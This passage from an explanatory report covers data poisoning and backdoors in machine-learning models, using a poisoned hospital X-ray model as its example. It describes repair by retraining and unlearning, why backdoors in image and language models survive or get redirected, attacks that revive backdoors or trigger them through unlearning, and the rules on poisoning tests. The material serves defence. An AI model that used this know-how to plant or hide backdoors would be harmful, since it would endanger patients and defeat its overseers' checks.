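Suppose signed records show that suspicious images came from one of the 50 hospitals. The team withdraws that hospital's 20,000 images, 2% of the data, and retrains on the rest. Removing the 250 poisoned images this way also removes 19,750 clean ones, which is usually worthwhile. The main exception is a hospital that supplies most of the examples of a rare disease.

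Removing only the images that reviewers have confirmed as poisoned is risky. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* studied how to repair a model when only some of the bad data has been identified. It manipulated 1% of a training set and found that removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining did not remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) make the same point in *Potion* about backdoors, which the remaining poison can put into the new model.

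Retraining also tests the suspicion. If a model retrained without the suspect hospital's images finds the cancers that the old one missed, while a model retrained with them still misses those cancers, the images are probably the cause. The team should repeat both runs to rule out chance. If the source could be any of three hospitals, the team can withdraw the images from all three and still keep 94% of its data.

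A team that trained one model per hospital and combined their votes could remove the suspect hospital's model and keep the other 49 without retraining.

If there were no records of who supplied each image, the team couldn't remove one source's images, so it would have to trust all million or start again. Starting again would be slow. If a radiologist needed one minute to check each image, a million would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. If the insider still had access, the new dataset might be poisoned too.

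Filtering the data is a weak compromise. The filter in the earlier example would miss 25 poisoned images, and nobody knows whether those would be enough to recreate the backdoor. The hospitals could also export their original images again and compare them with the central copies, which would reveal tampering that happened after the first export but not before it.

With or without records, the training data may contain errors that the poisoned model caused. If radiologists accepted its wrong "clear" readings, their reports may have become labels for later training. The team should correct those labels or leave the images out.

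### Training further on clean data

Further training on clean data is attractive because no one has to find the poisoned data first. In earlier experiments on language models, it removed some backdoors almost completely but barely affected others.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports another negative result, in which backdoors kept working after further training on ordinary web text. The study used six language models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. The further training was a control and lasted only 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, so a longer run might have done more.

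Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that whether further training on clean data repairs a poisoned model depends on the type of attack. When they poisoned 1,250 of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 to lower a model's overall accuracy, it fell to 69.6%. Further training on clean data, using a tenth of the original computation, raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% they got by retraining. But when the poison was meant to make the model misclassify particular images, this training typically failed to undo it, even though overall accuracy stayed high. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy could therefore think it had repaired the model.

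They tested a possible explanation on a simple linear model. The changes needed to undo the poisoning were almost at right angles to the changes that clean examples produced, so further training on clean examples did little to undo it.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training examples without full retraining. Researchers developed much of it for privacy, so that a company could delete a person's data from a model. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods, including further training on clean data. They gave each method every poisoned example, which a real hospital would rarely have, and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

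None of the eight methods completely removed the poison across the attacks tested, on either an image classifier or a small language model. Some methods made things worse. Retraining only the last few layers of the image model cut its accuracy from 81.7% to 49.9% in one test. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the poisoned examples, partly removed the targeted poison from the image model but lowered its accuracy by well over 10 percentage points.

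*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that gradient ascent can also redirect a backdoor instead of removing it. Gradient ascent lowers the model's score for the attacker's chosen answer and raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. Suppose an X-ray shows cancer, but the trigger makes the model rate it 90% likely to be clear, 8% infection and 2% cancer. Gradient ascent initially raises the infection score four times as fast as the cancer score, so the trigger may then produce "infection". The success rate of the original attack would fall to zero, but the model would still miss the cancer.

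Their own method takes ordinary texts, adds the trigger to a copy of each, and trains the model to treat both versions alike. In 30 of the 45 combinations of language model, dataset and attack they tested, it came closer to a cleanly retrained model than the best alternative did. In the worst case, a news-sorting model correctly classified only 46.8% of texts with the trigger, compared with 78.5% after clean retraining. The method needs a good estimate of the trigger, which the team got by first detecting likely poisoned examples.

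Other studies are more encouraging, at least for simple attacks. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parameters most associated with the bad data, removed a standard patch backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues tried the original method on their own attacks, it failed even with all the poison identified. They think their attacks were harder to undo. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

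A hospital that bought its model may not have the training data. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) use a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption to estimate how the poison changed the model's parameters, and then subtract that change. This nearly eliminated backdoors in their tests, but the hospital would need a good idea of what the trigger looks like.

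Bouger and colleagues tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. They found that training a model to ignore one known trigger sometimes disabled others too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that made the model switch to German also removed one that made it switch to French, but backdoors that produced a fixed sentence usually survived. The team suggests that defenders could plant their own backdoor and then remove it, which might also remove an attacker's. *BackFlush* (2026) proposes a similar procedure. Each trigger that Bouger and colleagues planted consisted of three unusual words, so the models may just have learned to ignore phrases of that kind.

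Attackers can exploit unlearning too. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes attacks that hide a backdoor behind camouflage examples and activate it by getting the model's owner to unlearn those examples. Builders should therefore retest a model after honouring deletion requests. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that malicious data can also slow unlearning, which raises computing costs.

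For the hospitals, unlearning is best as a temporary measure while they retrain, with a radiologist still reading every X-ray. It makes more sense as the main repair for a large language model that its owner can't afford to retrain.

### Testing the repair

If the team knows the trigger, it should add the trigger to X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and count how many the model reads correctly. Counting only wrong "clear" readings would miss a backdoor that has shifted to another answer. If the trigger is unknown, the team can test the model on the cases that raised suspicion, as long as those cases weren't used in the repair.

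Standard tests of unlearning can give false reassurance. They usually check whether an outsider can tell that a particular example was in the training data. Most of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried did well on such a test. But a stricter test, which looked for traces of random noise the team had added to some training examples, showed that the models still retained information about those examples.

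An attacker may also be able to revive a backdoor that seems to have been removed. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) considers attackers who repeatedly query a repaired model to find inputs that reactivate what remains of the backdoor. A public chatbot is more exposed to this attack than a model that only hospital staff can use.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring a system gradually, with extra monitoring and approval from leaders at the main stages. The lung cancer model could first run without anyone seeing its answers, then reorder the radiologists' queue, and only later return to its full role. The hospitals should close the route the attacker used before they begin restoring the model.

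### Reviewing past decisions

Repairing the model does nothing for patients it has already misread. Suppose a hospital used the poisoned model for 180 days and read 500 X-rays a day. As in the monitoring example, the trigger appears in one X-ray in 1,000, always in a group that makes up 1% of patients. The number of X-rays to read again depends on what the hospital has learned:

| What the hospital can use | X-rays to read again |
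|---|---|
| Only the dates when the model was in use | 90,000 |
| A trusted second model that normally disagrees on 4% of cases | About 3,700 |
| The affected group | 900 |
| The affected group and the second model | About 120 |
| The trigger itself | 90 |

The second model can quickly reread all 90,000 stored X-rays, and radiologists can start with those that it flags but the poisoned model called clear. Among these, they should first review patients whose cancers may still be treatable. The hospital can only do this if it has logged which model version read each X-ray.

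The hospital also has to decide whom to tell and when. Contacting all 90,000 patients immediately would frighten many people who were never at risk, while waiting for a complete review could delay treatment. A reasonable compromise is to contact each patient as soon as a radiologist finds a likely error in their case, unless the law requires earlier notice.

A bank can run stored loan applications through its repaired model and offer a new decision to people it may have wrongly refused. Fraudulent payments are harder to reverse, but checking who received them may help identify the attacker.

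## What do laws and official guidance ask for?

Few binding rules require anyone to test an AI system for poisoning. The European Union's AI Act names data poisoning, but that provision will not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices. US law requires manufacturers of connected medical devices to plan for security flaws. But the medical-device guidance that names data poisoning appears to still be a draft, and much of the other official guidance is not binding.

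### The AI Act's provision on poisoning

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that need outside certification, such as the hospitals' lung cancer model, and systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires the security measures for such a system to include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to two attacks on training, data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means tampering with pretrained components. The article therefore covers both the insider who adds X-rays and the vendor who supplies a backdoored base model. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which a model's biased answers influence its later inputs.

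The words "where appropriate" in Article 15 leave a lot to the builder's judgment. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in the article, since the measures have to suit the risks and circumstances. The article doesn't set a detection rate or prescribe a particular test, so a builder could argue that access controls and hashes are enough, and never try to poison a copy of its own system.

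Article 15 is also unclear about insiders. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and a technician who adds X-rays as part of the job is not clearly unauthorised or a third party. But its sentence on poisoning has no such limit, so the better reading is that it covers insiders too.

Other parts of the Act require builders to document the origin and labelling of their training data and to monitor the system after sale. The documentation is a written description, so a builder could comply without hashes or signatures. Builders and users must also keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that tampering with a radiology model would take 6 to 12 months to notice, so that minimum looks short.

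### When it applies

The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley says the main reason for the first delay was that the technical standards builders would use to show compliance were late.

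Some systems could avoid the requirements for much longer. A vendor that has lawfully sold one copy of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new X-rays would count as a significant change. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Cooley's summary gives that date for all public-authority systems, but the regulation gives it in the paragraph on older ones.

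The AI Act's requirements for medical devices could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the Act's requirements, including Article 15, for those products. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, stresses that the requirements still apply directly to devices for now. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would exempt devices from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later reinstated some of them.

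Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing for "systemic" risks. It does not specifically require them to look for poisoned data, and the testing duty does not extend to a hospital that builds on such a model.

### US rules for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Many of them are "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Under section 524B of the main US law on drugs and devices, which Congress added in 2022, a company that seeks authorisation for a cyber device must provide:

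- a plan to find and fix security vulnerabilities after sale
- processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure
- a bill of materials that lists the device's software components

The company must also release patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws.

These duties fit ordinary software flaws better than poisoned models. The bill of materials covers software, and the law does not mention training data. The FDA treats a patch as a change to the device's code, whereas removing a backdoor usually means retraining the model. Companies often learn of vulnerabilities from public databases, but a backdoor in one company's model would not be listed there until somebody found it.

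The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains how to comply and adds non-binding recommendations. One is penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device, before authorisation and at regular intervals afterwards. Another is an analysis of how one attack could harm many patients at once, which would be a natural place to consider a poisoned model.

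Retraining creates a further problem, because the FDA normally reviews a device as it stands at one point in time. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to link each planned update to procedures for data, testing, cybersecurity and monitoring. The lung cancer model's plan could, for example, commit the manufacturer to verifying signatures and running a poison filter before every retraining. Without that commitment, images poisoned after the FDA's review could enter the model through an update the agency never examines.

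The FDA has addressed data poisoning directly, but only in a draft. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the January 2025 draft lists data poisoning among the threats to AI devices. The FDA's page for the draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), labels it "Not for implementation". The FDA put the final version on its "B-list" for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* explains that the agency intends to publish B-list items only "as resources permit". No final version appears to have been published.

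The draft still seems to have had an effect. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of the questions concerned products whose only connection was a USB port. The law firm also lists hashes on training data among the FDA's recommendations. This is one firm's experience, and the firm sells advice on such submissions. But a company that wants its device authorised has good reason to answer the FDA's questions, even those based on a draft.

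None of this covers AI that is not a medical device. Congress excluded software for hospital administration and electronic patient records from the definition of a medical device, along with some software that advises clinicians. Health-care workers in Chang and colleagues' survey encountered AI most often in these areas.

### Sector guidance and an executive order

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's November 2025 guidance, published as a set of previews of longer guides, is more specific about the threat but voluntary. Tamang reports that the council identifies model poisoning, data corruption and adversarial attacks as threats that need dedicated defences, both in the design of AI devices and in incident response. In the previews, the council also encourages continuous monitoring and bills of materials for AI.

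Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, binds federal agencies, not hospitals. According to Tamang, it directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools. It also tells agencies to consider whether federal grants could pay for advanced AI that finds software vulnerabilities, and sets up a process for reviewing large frontier models before release. The order does not mention data poisoning, but a rural hospital might use the help to secure its image archive, which would make it harder for an outsider to plant X-rays there.

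### Banking

Bank supervisors regulated models long before they worried about poisoning. The best-known US text is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It advises banks to check the quality of a model's data, have people other than its developers validate it, and monitor it in use, even if they bought the model from a vendor. These checks could expose a poisoned model, but the guidance is about honest error and misuse, not sabotage. Regulators have since revisited it, so banks should check for newer text.

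The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires firms selected by supervisors to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. The testers could try to poison a fraud detector's training data, but the law does not require them to.

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud. Article 15 will therefore apply to a bank's credit-scoring system but generally not to its fraud detector, even though fraudsters have an obvious motive to manipulate it.

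### Defence

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires tests showing that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. This is the strongest adversarial testing requirement among these rules. However, the directive covers only weapons, so it would not apply to a model that summarises intelligence reports. Its tests may also not cover tampering with training data, because an adversary in a field test may only jam a sensor.

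Congress addressed poisoning more directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The act requires the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys that covers supply chain risks, including data poisoning. Suppliers will have to follow the framework only once the department writes it into their contracts.

### The rules compared

| Rule or guidance | Status | Provenance records? | Monitoring after deployment? | Adversarial testing? |
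|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Written description of data origins | Yes | Poisoning measures "where appropriate", with no set test |
| US section 524B, medical devices | Binding, passed in 2022 | Software only | Yes, for security flaws | Not named |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Advice, February 2026 | Software only | Advised | Penetration testing advised |
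| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft, January 2025 | Hashes on training data advised | Advised | Advised |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council | Advice, November 2025 | AI bills of materials encouraged | Encouraged | Resilience testing encouraged |
| Executive Order 14409 | Binding on agencies, June 2026 | No | No | Review of large frontier models only |
| US bank guidance, SR 11-7 | Advice, 2011 | Data checks and documentation | Advised | No |
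| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding since January 2025 | Not for training data | Yes, for computer systems | Yes, for selected firms |
| US Directive 3000.09, weapons | Binding within the department, January 2023 | No | Retesting after changes | Yes, but not specifically poisoning |

### Are poisoning tests optional?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that regulators rarely require adversarial testing of clinical AI, and the table mostly supports them. Suppose the vendor of the lung cancer model fully complies with section 524B. Its software list is complete, it releases patches on time, and its servers even pass a penetration test. If a technician at one hospital has added 250 poisoned X-rays, the vendor could do all of this work without examining them.

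A defender of the present rules can point out that general duties are broad on purpose. "Reasonable assurance" of security does not exclude attacks on training data. The FDA's quality rules, which have incorporated an international standard for medical devices since February 2026, require manufacturers to manage risks throughout a device's life. A manufacturer that left a well-known attack out of its risk analysis would struggle to justify the omission, which the FDA can ask about before authorising the device. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders consider the agency's existing powers adequate, while others want new ones, especially for monitoring devices after release. Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs more authority for that monitoring.

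If regulators required one particular scanner, a dishonest vendor could train its model to pass, and honest vendors might stop checking their models once they had a certificate.

Regulators can probably already demand a poisoning test, as the defenders argue, but a test may not happen unless the reviewer asks for it or the manufacturer thinks of it. A reasonable compromise would be to require builders of high-risk systems to state how much data an insider or supplier could alter, and then either test against that amount or explain why they haven't. Builders could still choose their own test method, but it would be harder for them to overlook poisoning.

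### What an auditor could inspect

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist includes yes-or-no items, such as whether the builder has completed and recorded robustness tests. An auditor can check these quickly, but a weak test earns the same "yes" as a demanding one. Following particular items through the system is more revealing. At the 50 hospitals, an auditor could:

- choose 300 training images at random, recompute their hashes, and trace each one back to a scanner and a signature
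- compare the hash of the model on the clinical computers with the hash in the test report
- compare the threat model with the actual list of accounts that can add or relabel images
- read the full report of the latest poisoning exercise, including the poison budget and what the defenders missed
- pick several old monitoring alarms and ask who investigated them and what they found
- check one past retraining against the change plan that the FDA authorised

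If all 300 images trace back correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are broken. This is good evidence that the records are well kept, but very weak evidence that the data hasn't been poisoned. The sample has only about a 7% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned images, and an insider's images would have valid records anyway.

Auditing a bought model is harder because most of the evidence belongs to the vendor. The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit the original report of any outside security test and describe the testers' independence, methods and findings. A hospital could require the same in its purchase contract, along with access to the training data's provenance records, and would have the most leverage to negotiate these terms before signing.
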